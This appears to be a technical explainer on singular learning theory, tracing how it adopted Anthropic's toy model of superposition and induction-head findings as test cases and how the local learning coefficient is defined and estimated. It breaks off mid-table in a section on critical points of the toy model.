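# Singular learning theory and its test cases from Anthropic: toy models of superposition and induction heads

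## Which lab problems did the theory adopt, and why?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of how statistical models learn from data. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over about two decades. It covers models, including neural networks, in which many different settings of the internal numbers produce the same behaviour. In 2023 a small group of researchers proposed using SLT for AI safety and trying it first on two phenomena that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had described the year before. One is a miniature network that stores more concepts than it seems to have room for. The other is the induction head, a mechanism that a language model uses to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

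### Networks, training and interpretability

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It turns an input into an output by multiplying, adding and applying simple nonlinear steps. The loss measures how wrong the outputs are, on average, over the data. Training is a search for parameters with low loss, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD takes a small random batch of examples, calculates how the loss on that batch would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A loss curve plots the loss against the number of steps. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape over all parameter settings, training follows a path that leads mostly downhill. Singular learning theory (SLT) is a theory about the shape of that landscape.

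Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At every position, it outputs a probability for each possible next token. Attention heads in the layers move information between positions. For the current position, a head computes a weight for each earlier position, then adds processed information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Most transformers also contain multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Researchers sometimes leave out the MLPs because an "attention-only" model is easier to analyze.

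Nobody writes the algorithm that a trained network runs, so interpretability research tries to explain it from the network itself. The best-known branch is mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines as aiming to understand the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. Its explanations usually refer to features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and circuits, which are groups of components that jointly carry out some step. This work matters for safety because someone who can see which internal structures produce a model's outputs has a better chance of predicting or fixing dangerous outputs.

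### The toy model of superposition

Neurons often respond to more than one feature, which makes networks much harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works only if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, and the network can tolerate some interference between them.

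Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network in which they could watch this happen. It is an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1, so that S sets the sparsity. A matrix W compresses x to m numbers, with m smaller than n. The transpose of the same matrix expands them again, and a final step called ReLU replaces negative results by zero:

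h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here b is a list of adjustable offsets, the biases. The loss is the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature and summed over the data:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. When m is 2, one can draw these columns as arrows in a plane.

When the network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, how it arranges the features depends on their sparsity. On dense data, it represents the two most important features as perpendicular arrows and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it keeps four features, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it keeps all five, and the arrows form a pentagon.

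Elhage and colleagues could say why. Suppose exactly one feature is active, at value 1. The loss then splits into two sums:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))²  +  Σ(i≠j) Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as more features get full-length arrows. The right-hand sum measures interference, which occurs when activity in feature i leaks into the output for feature j because their arrows point partly the same way. If the arrows are more than 90° apart, the product Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative and the ReLU removes the leak. A pair of opposite arrows therefore adds no interference unless both features are active at once, which is rare when features are sparse. In a pentagon of unit arrows, neighbours still overlap (their product is about 0.31), and a slightly negative bias reduces the leak. Without the ReLU, any nonzero product adds to the loss, so a purely linear network never gains by storing more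 features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues reported two easily confused kinds of sudden change. One occurs when the experimenter varies the data and compares the best solutions. Starting from a regular pentagon of five equal features, they made one feature rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two pairs of opposite features, with the rare feature at zero. The loss curves of the two arrangements cross at that point, so this is a first-order phase change in the physicist's sense.

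The other sort happens within a single training run. To describe it, Elhage and colleagues assigned each feature a dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the arrow Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature in an opposite pair has dimensionality 1/2, one in a pentagon 2/5, one in a triangle 2/3. In models with many features, these fractions did not drift during training. They jumped from one value to another, features swapped places, and the loss dropped suddenly as they did so. In a smaller model with six features in three dimensions, training passed through several distinct regimes, each of them a recognisable geometric rearrangement and each visible in the loss curve. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps of this kind. They did not pursue it. Their subject was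 the finished network, they called the look at training a "brief detour", and they left the detailed investigation to others. They also thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Toy models have nonetheless stayed in use at Anthropic, where Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, took one up for a related problem.

### Induction heads

The other result concerns language models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) set out to explain in-context learning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They defined it as the fall in a model's loss from early tokens in a text to later ones, which happens because the model uses the earlier text to predict what follows.

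Their candidate mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. In their example, the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the name "Dursleys" recurs. Suppose the model splits it into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". On the first occurrence, a head in an earlier layer (a previous-token head) copies into each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of "leys" records that "urs" came before. When "urs" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, matches it to that record and attends to the earlier "leys". It then copies that token forward, which raises the probability of "leys" as the next token. More generally, after a sequence A B … A, the model predicts B. This works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training. The mechanism can also cause errors. In the same passage "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley", and models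 that had acquired the mechanism did worse than before on the first appearance of "Mrs Potter".

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) until the model had trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve has a small bump there, the only interruption in its steadily flattening descent. The bump is notable because the curve averages over so many kinds of prediction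 that most new skills leave no visible trace on it. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The fact that induction heads form just as in-context learning improves is only weak evidence that they cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues noted that some other ability forming at the same moment, such as composing layers in general, might explain both. To test for cause, they altered the architecture so that each position's key, which a head matches against, could mix in the key of the previous position. This change lets an induction head form without a second layer. One-layer models with the change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from trained models, a procedure known as ablation, and found that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only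 models came from induction heads.

The case was strongest in those small models because they were easier to analyze. Without MLPs, in-context learning has to be more or less a sum of contributions from separate heads, so removing a head measures its share. With MLPs, heads and MLPs interact, and the measurement is harder to interpret. Anthropic researchers had also worked out from the weights how an induction head functions in a two-layer attention-only model, which they could not do once MLPs were present. For their full-scale models, they had no ablations and only about 15 snapshots of training, so they claimed only a correlation. Later work has filled in part of the gap. For example, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on a synthetic prediction task. Without their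 induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse, while removing an equal number of other heads did little or no harm.

### How the theory reached AI safety

SLT, which originally had no connection with these lab problems, is a theory of Bayesian learning. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every parameter setting and revises it as data arrive; the revised probabilities are the posterior. Textbook statistics assumes that different parameters give different predictions, in which case the posterior narrows smoothly around the best setting. Neural networks violate this assumption, and Watanabe's theory describes how their posterior can jump from one region of parameter space to a quite different one as the number of data samples grows.

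Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, had come to SLT through an interest in deep learning. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he told Filan that the link to alignment was the idea of Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote to ask whether SLT had anything to offer there. Murfet initially said no. He changed his mind after reading more of the alignment literature, and sketched how the jumps the theory describes might help explain how structure develops in a network, by analogy with developmental biology. A summit on SLT and alignment followed, from 19 June to 1 July 2023. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, announced a week of tutorials and a week of research talks. About 140 people attended online and 40 in person, according to the organisers' count on the funding site Manifund.

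People working on singular learning theory were already discussing Anthropic's two papers. Liam Carroll's introduction to the theory, *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, gives both as examples of phase transitions that might matter for interpretability, along with a study of grokking (when a network suddenly starts to generalise long after fitting its training data). At the summit, Gerraty's (2023) talk, *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew largely on Anthropic publications.

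### The plan of July 2023

On 12 July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden published a research programme, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, on the forum LessWrong. Developmental interpretability, as they named it, studies how structure forms in a network step by step during training, whereas mechanistic interpretability usually starts from the trained network. Their two main motivating examples were the toy model and the induction-head paper.

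They also listed other work on phase transitions in training: McGrath and colleagues on how the game-playing program AlphaZero acquired chess knowledge, Michaud and colleagues on a model of scaling in which networks learn skills in discrete units, and Simon and colleagues on stepwise progress in self-supervised learning. None of these has its own place in the work plan.

Hoogland and colleagues gave three reasons for focusing on phase transitions. Transitions exist, as the examples show. They are easy to find, since in physics certain measurable quantities diverge at a transition and large-scale order appears. And they may be universal, in the way that every mouse is different but has the same organs in the same places; without some such regularity, researchers could learn nothing about one network by studying another. The second and third reasons are weaker than they look, because both appeal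 to properties of second-order phase transitions. The changes between arrangements that Elhage and colleagues had been able to classify were first-order, and they occurred as the data varied, not during training.

In the discussion under the post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered what may be a better argument. He argued that a network changes slowly between transitions, so observers can extrapolate. Extrapolation fails at a transition, which makes transitions the moments that matter for safety, however much of the network's knowledge forms in them. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, later reviewed the post favourably but was not convinced that transitions should be the central object. Kosoy would have focused on generalisation, meaning how a network behaves on data it was not trained on.

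Hoogland and colleagues themselves stated a more basic difficulty. The transitions in SLT are Bayesian phase transitions, in which the posterior, which is spread over all parameter settings, shifts its weight as the number of samples grows. Anthropic's researchers had seen dynamical transitions, in which one network on one SGD run leaves a plateau in the loss. An SGD run is rather like a single particle, and physics has no notion of a phase transition for a single particle. The programme rests on a conjecture that most of what people call phase transitions in training are also transitions in SLT's sense. The argument for it is that the geometry of the loss landscape causes both. This makes a connection plausible, but only experiments could show how closely the two kinds of transition correspond.

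The first phase, planned for six months, therefore consisted of "sanity checks". The group would complete the analysis of the toy model, do the same for induction heads, and then study a range of networks known to contain circuits, from vision to code. In these networks, it planned to detect transitions with several measures, including the learning coefficient (SLT's measure of complexity), sort the weights involved at each transition into state, control and irrelevant variables, and compare the results with what mechanistic interpretability finds at the end of training. Much of this third step remained undone for some time. In its closing report on Manifund, the group could cite a finished paper for the toy model and another for induction heads, but it had yet to sort the variables.

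Work on the toy model had already begun when the plan appeared. Preliminary work had featured in a lecture at the summit, and Hoogland and colleagues wrote that the relation between the two kinds of transition had been "verified by hand" there. The same document listed the analysis as still to be completed, so "verified" was probably an overstatement. Chen and colleagues finished the work that October, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). Even so, Hoogland and colleagues had good reason to expect a favourable result from their first check before they announced it, while the outcome for induction heads was less certain.

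### What the founders hoped to learn

In the interviews, the founders say they chose these problems because they were still unsure about their own theory. Murfet told Filan that a year earlier the group itself had been sceptical, and that it was not clear that the predicted jumps would occur even in toy settings. SLT's central formula describes the posterior in the limit of very many samples, and the smaller terms it leaves out are largely unknown, so at realistic sample sizes they could swamp the effect. A toy system is the natural place to check this because one can list the competing arrangements and compare them. Small language models came next because success in a toy system would not show whether anything similar happens in a network that does something useful. Murfet conceded that in mid-2023 the whole proposal was "quite speculative".

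Jesse Hoogland gave Filan a similar account of the aim in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. By then he was executive director of Timaeus, the nonprofit that grew out of the programme in October 2023. He said that SLT makes fairly concrete predictions about which changes can occur during learning, but for the Bayesian case, and that much of the work is seeing how far they transfer to SGD. He also said that the group's later experiments used two-layer attention-only transformers inspired by the ones in which Anthropic had discovered the induction circuit. *Timaeus's First Four Months* adds a practical concern, which was that nobody knew whether SLT's main quantities could be estimated at all in networks of a useful size.

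Scientific reasons are enough to explain the choice of these two papers, and neither founder mentions Anthropic's standing as a reason. A new measuring instrument has to be tested on objects whose properties are known by other means, and the papers described in unusual detail what the finished structure was and roughly when it appeared. Both also stopped short of a theory of training, which left a clear opening for a theory of learning. Elhage and colleagues left the jumps to future work. Olsson and colleagues compared their method to studying a brain by watching it develop, and suggested that the bump might connect interpretability with the study of learning dynamics.

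The same features limit what the two cases could establish. The four ways Hoogland and colleagues said their plan could fail help show these limits. Transitions might be too infrequent, with most important structure forming gradually. They might be so frequent that focusing on them simplifies nothing. They might be too large, each involving most of the network, so the network would need reinterpreting every time. Or they might be too isolated, yielding structures that nobody can assemble into an account of the whole model.

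They responded to the danger of overly large transitions by citing evidence that learning tends to stay within a small part of parameter space. A later result on induction heads is consistent with this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved for a simplified transformer and a minimal task that training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace, and found in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. It is unclear how far this holds in a full language model.

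The two test cases give almost no evidence of how common transitions are, because they were chosen for sudden changes that other people had already seen in them. Hoogland and colleagues come close to saying this when they illustrate the "too infrequent" outcome with a world in which induction heads form in a transition and nearly everything else does not. Murfet later gave Filan a reason why induction heads might be exceptional in at least one respect. A large model learns many unrelated things at once, so its overall loss can keep falling while one structure is stuck on a plateau. Only a change that affects nearly everything the model does, as the switch to in-context learning might, would show up in the loss curve. Any other transitions would be local to some of the weights or some of the data, and finding them would take a more sensitive measure than the loss.

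## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is SLT's candidate for a more sensitive measure. It describes how much room there is to change the parameters around one setting without raising the loss, so two networks with the same loss can have very different LLCs. The LLC has an exact definition, but for nearly all networks it can't be calculated, so researchers estimate it by random sampling, which is much less reliable.

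### Regular and singular models

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. If the data follow y = x, every pair whose product is 1 fits them perfectly, including a = 1 and b = 1, or a = 2 and b = ½. These pairs form a curve, and no amount of data will single out one point on it.

A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small parameter change in each direction, and it is positive definite when a change in any direction produces some response. A model that fails either condition is singular. The network abx fails both, because a and b can change without changing the predictions as long as their product stays the same.

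Larger networks have many more freedoms of this kind. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. If a neuron never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any values. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, separate freedoms that exist throughout parameter space, such as the doubling and halving, from those that exist only in some regions or for some data, such as the inactive neuron's outgoing weights. The LLC is informative because the local freedoms differ from one solution to another.

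### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Let w* be a parameter setting at which the loss has a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of settings near w* whose loss is within ε of that minimum. The LLC, written λ, is the rate at which V(ε) shrinks as ε approaches zero.

With one parameter, the volume is the length of an interval. If the loss is w², it stays within ε as long as w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. Halving ε divides this length by 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). Halving ε divides this length by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, so the LLC is 1/4. If the loss does not depend on w, the interval never shrinks and the LLC is 0. At ε = 0.0001, the interval is 0.02 long for w² and 0.2 long for w⁴.

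Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give the general definition, which adapts Watanabe's to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out. The same λ comes from repeated halving:

λ = −lim log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with half as much excess loss, since specifying which half of a region a point lies in takes one bit.

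In a regular model with d parameters, each parameter contributes 1/2, so the LLC is d/2. The network abx has two parameters, but its LLC is 1/2 rather than 1 because only movement across the curve raises the loss. The LLC is not always a sum of such contributions. Lau and colleagues give the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, whose LLC is 1/4 because most of the low-loss volume lies close to the line w₂ = 0.

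The usual tool for measuring flatness is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The second derivative of w⁴ is 12w², which is zero at the minimum. It is also zero for a loss that doesn't depend on w, so the Hessian can't distinguish the two cases, even though only the quartic loss constrains w. The LLC does distinguish them. However, it doesn't distinguish w² from 100w², as the Hessian does, because the factor of 100 changes the constant c and leaves the exponent at 1/2. The LLC is therefore not a measure of sharpness. One advantage is that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues prove. The Hessian can change even when the function doesn't, for example when a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved. The drawback is that a parameter with an LLC of 1/2 may affect the output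 a great deal or hardly at all, which *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates with a one-parameter example.

People often gloss a low LLC as "simple", which needs some care. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter between 0 and 1 that blends two functions:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

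Here f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model implements the table, the squared error grows only as w¹⁶, so the LLC is 1/16. Near w = 1, where it implements the identity, the LLC is 1/2. By this measure, the lookup table is much simpler than the identity. The LLC measures how precisely one must set this particular model's parameters to get a function. Whether that agrees with any wider notion of simplicity in real networks is an open question.

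### Free energy: accuracy against complexity

The LLC matters in SLT because it helps determine where a Bayesian learner's posterior concentrates. After n samples, the posterior gives each setting w a weight proportional to e^(−nL(w)) times its prior weight. The free energy F of a region is the negative logarithm of the region's total weight, so lower free energy means higher probability.

A rough argument shows how the LLC comes in. A setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n has almost no weight. The weight of the region is therefore about e^(−nL(w*)) times the volume of settings within 1/n of the minimum. That volume is V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

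F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n

The exact expansion also has slower-growing terms, the largest of which is −(m − 1) log log n, and a bounded remainder.

The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only in proportion to log n. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solution A has a loss of 0.12 and an LLC of 10, and that solution B is more accurate but more complex, with a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 40.

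| Samples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Solution with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 189 | 376 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,292 | 1,368 | A |
| 20,000 | 2,499 | 2,396 | B |
| 100,000 | 12,115 | 10,461 | B |

The two free energies are equal at about 14,400 samples. A difference of 5 means posterior odds of about 150 to 1, and the odds go from 150 to 1 for A to 150 to 1 for B within about 560 samples. The posterior moves from one solution to the other while the solutions themselves stay the same, which is a Bayesian phase transition. The neglected terms can shift the crossover, and a constant difference of 10 between the two regions would move it by about 560 samples.

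*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses the same formula to compare solutions with equal loss. The loss terms then cancel, so the solution with the lower LLC has more weight. Watanabe calls this internal model selection. If A and B both had a loss of 0.10, A would lead by 30 log n, or 276 at 10,000 samples, and its lead would keep growing as n increases. Wang and Murfet describe the idea that SGD also tends to find the solutions on which the posterior concentrates as a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem.

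### The estimator

Nobody can measure a volume in a space of a million dimensions directly, and the integral behind the free energy is just as hard. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) traces the usual way round this to a result that Watanabe published in 2013. One samples settings from a version of the posterior that is artificially spread out, and looks at how far their average loss lies above the minimum:

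λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*))

E[L(w)] is the average loss of the sampled settings. β is an inverse temperature, so lowering it spreads the samples further. In Watanabe's theorem, β is about 1/log n.

The one-parameter examples show why this works. If w is sampled with probability proportional to e^(−nβw²), the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If w is instead sampled with probability proportional to e^(−nβw⁴), the average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. In both cases the estimator recovers the exponent without measuring a volume.

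Watanabe's method originally served to find a global learning coefficient, for which the samples must cover the best minima wherever they are. Lau and colleagues made it local by adding a penalty for distance from w*, so that the sampling distribution becomes

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. They draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with random noise added at every step. The procedure is as follows.

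1. Start at the trained parameters w* and record their loss.
2. Take a random batch of data, and compute the loss on it and the gradient of that loss.
3. Move the parameters by −(η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)], where η is the step size, and add Gaussian noise of variance η to each one.
4. Record the batch loss and repeat, usually for hundreds or thousands of steps.
5. Discard the early losses, from before the curve levelled off, and average the rest.
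6. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

With a million training examples, nβ is about 72,400. If the loss at w* is 0.500 and the average loss over the sampled settings is 0.501, the estimated LLC is about 72.

Each SGLD step takes roughly as much compute as a step of SGD. A more exact sampler would use the whole dataset at each step and reject some proposed moves to correct numerical errors. Lau and colleagues compared the two samplers on a small ReLU network, with datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The estimates agreed, and SGLD was much faster.

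### Assumptions and departures from them

The theory requires w* to be a local minimum of the loss, and at least as degenerate as any equally good setting nearby. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not a minimum. If sampling starts there, the gradient can move the parameters to lower loss, so that the average loss falls below the starting loss and the estimate comes out negative, which a true LLC never is. Lau and colleagues advise smaller steps, shorter runs or a larger γ, but warn that small steps and short runs may explore too little of the neighbourhood, and that a large γ can outweigh the effect of the loss. The problem matters particularly for developmental interpretability, which estimates the LLC at many checkpoints during training.

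Watanabe's theorem also concerns the limit of infinitely many samples, and a neighbourhood with a definite edge. In practice n is finite, and the penalty keeps the samples close without any edge. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the substitution leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable γ, and their proof stops short of that. Ji and colleagues derive what the estimator returns in the easy case where the loss is exactly quadratic, with curvature μᵢ in direction i:

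λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ)

A direction contributes close to 1/2 to the estimate only if nβμᵢ is much larger than γ. For example, when nβ = 72,400, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 contributes 0.49 if γ = 1 but only 0.21 if γ = 100, although its true contribution is 1/2. At finite n, the estimate therefore depends on how many directions are steep enough to contribute close to 1/2 at the chosen settings.

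There is also no proof that the sampling works. Existing guarantees for SGLD require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, or a similar condition. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that such conditions fail even for networks that consist only of matrix multiplications, if they have more than one layer. They regard the success of local sampling as an unexplained empirical fact.

The estimate depends heavily on the sampling settings, above all the step size. If the step size is too small, the samples don't spread out before the run ends, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the run diverges. Lau and colleagues used step sizes between 0.00000002 and 0.0000005 with γ = 1 for one set of networks. For a small language model, they used a step size of 0.001 and γ = 100, and set β to 1/log 100, as though there were only 100 data points. *Using physics-inspired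 Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports five experiments on small networks with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003, tuned each time for numerical stability. Estimates made with such different settings are not comparable. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing relative values between similar models, with the same sampling settings throughout.

### Checks against known values

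Checking the estimates requires networks whose true LLC is known, such as deep linear networks. These are stacks of matrices with no nonlinear steps, like abx on a larger scale, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi has derived an exact formula for their learning coefficients. A single matrix could compute anything such a network computes, but the network's loss landscape is highly degenerate. In the randomly drawn examples that Lau and colleagues plot, the coefficient falls as layers are added, even though the number of parameters rises.

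Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million. They report between 93 and 100 networks in each of the smaller classes and 54 in the largest. Computing resources limited the numbers, and some runs diverged. They sampled for 10,000 or 50,000 steps and kept the last tenth. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both when sampling started from a minimum chosen by construction and when it started from one found by SGD.

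This was a good result, but the test was slightly loose. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions of a network, while the estimates were for perfect solutions picked at random, whose LLC could be higher. To fix this, Hitchcock and Hoogland used more recent mathematics that gives the exact LLC at a given solution. They compared five samplers at the most degenerate solutions of networks with 100,000 to 100 million parameters. They also compared them at more typical solutions, but only for networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation becomes too slow beyond that. Each run had 50,000 steps and a million data points.

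Every sampler reached an average error of about zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at those step sizes. In the smaller networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size to each parameter, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of solutions correctly. It was also easier to tune, because it fails obviously when the steps are too large, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number. But it overestimated the LLC at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

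The tests are also limited because deep linear networks do not show the full extent of possible degeneracy, as Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge. In these networks, the LLC always equals half the number of dimensions in which one can leave the set of perfect solutions, so a case like w⁴, where the LLC is lower than that, never occurs. The best validation available therefore provides little evidence about LLC estimates for quartic directions, which the LLC can in principle detect and the Hessian cannot.

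### Estimation in larger models

Beyond linear networks, the true LLC is not known, so estimates can only be judged by whether they are stable and vary in a sensible way. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different SGD settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with a lower estimated LLC and better accuracy on new images. Training loss could not distinguish most of these networks because it was near zero. For a digit-recognition network with 1.9 million parameters, the estimates were around 1,000, whereas a regular model of that size would have an LLC of more than 900,000. For a two-layer attention-only transformer with 3.3 million parameters, the estimates barely changed across ten training runs.

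By 2026, researchers had applied the method to models about two thousand times larger. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies preconditioned SGLD to transformers, and Ji and colleagues cite it for estimates on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They also cite work that applied the related susceptibility methods to a 9-billion-parameter reward model. The calculation is therefore feasible at that size, but this doesn't establish that it still measures the LLC.

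Ji and colleagues tested this with Pythia-1B on the task of closing nested brackets. They ran SGLD on five components and on the whole model, at four points in training, with the standard settings of the software that most of this research uses. At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative for each combination of settings, and none of the 48 sampling chains ended in the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same. The chains left that region because of the noise. With a step size of 0.00001, the noise over 160 steps spreads each parameter by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04, roughly three times the typical size of a weight in this model. Holding the samples in place would require a γ of about 700,000 instead of 100, and at that strength the loss has no perceptible influence on where they go.

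This is a serious warning, but it does not show that the published estimates for large models are wrong. Ji and colleagues used short chains and plain SGLD, the least stable of the options. Pythia-1B also gets only about 60% of closing brackets right, so its parameters were probably far from a minimum for this task, where negative estimates are expected. The model may do better on text like its training data.

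One response is to estimate the local volume itself instead of the rate at which it shrinks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this, using only a few samples and no distance penalty. Ji and colleagues kept the LLC estimator but restricted the samples to the region where predictions are preserved. The loss there was almost perfectly quadratic. In a selection of 33 components, the median correction for quartic terms was 0.03% of the estimate at one of the coldest settings they sampled. As they lowered the temperature further, the calculated number of constrained directions kept rising without levelling off, because the curvatures form a continuous range with no gap between steep and flat. For this model and task, the estimate depends on the chosen temperature, and the Hessian also contains nearly all the information in it.

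## What did the toy model of superposition show?

Anthropic's toy model of superposition is small enough that researchers can calculate the LLC of some of its solutions exactly, which lets them test SLT without relying on the estimator. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen and colleagues predicted how many samples a Bayesian learner would need before it switched from one arrangement of features to another. When they sampled the posterior, the switch happened near the predicted number, although their calculation contains an unexplained factor of two. When they trained the model with SGD, the estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped to a new plateau. It is much less certain how closely the two findings are connected.

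### An exact formula for the loss

Chen and colleagues mainly studied the model with six equally important features and two hidden dimensions. It has 18 parameters, because each feature has an arrow with two coordinates and a bias. They took sparsity to its limit, where exactly one feature is active in every input. Each feature is equally likely to be the active one, and its value μ is a random number between 0 and 1.

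This makes the loss easy to calculate. As in the formula of Elhage and colleagues for a single active feature, the loss combines the error in that feature's own output with its leaks into the other outputs. Each error depends only on μ, so one can average its square by elementary integration. For example, if the product p = Wᵢ·Wⱼ is positive and feature j has a negative bias b, the average squared leak from feature i into feature j is

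∫₀¹ ReLU(pμ + b)² dμ = (p + b)³ / 3p

as long as p + b is positive, and zero otherwise. Adding up the terms for all pairs of features and dividing by six gives the exact loss at any parameter setting, without generating any data.

Chen and colleagues used the formula to look for critical points, which are settings where the gradient of the loss is zero. SGD slows down near a critical point, so a plateau in the loss curve may be a sign of one. According to SLT, the posterior should also concentrate around critical points. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues had observed was a critical point, as were several other regular polygons. In these solutions, the represented features have equal biases, and their arrows have equal lengths and equal angles between neighbouring arrows. Any other feature has an arrow of length zero and, in the standard case, a negative bias, so its output is always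 zero.

Chen and colleagues numerically solved a pair of polynomial equations to find the lengths and biases for polygons with five to eight sides. The arrows have length 1.17 and bias −0.28 in the pentagon, and length 1.32 and bias −0.62 in the hexagon. In the square, they have length 1 and no bias. But when the number of features was between 9 and 203 and not a multiple of four, the equations had no solution in which all the features form one regular polygon.

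For six features, Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of critical points, though they did not claim that the list was complete. Fifteen of the families are variants of the square. In some variants, a feature that isn't a corner of the square has a bias of 1/12, so the network always outputs 1/12 for it, which is the feature's average value and therefore the best constant guess. A corner of the square can also be "dead", with a bias so negative that its output never activates.

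### The pentagon and the hexagon

They could calculate exact LLCs for three of the families:

| Arrangement | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
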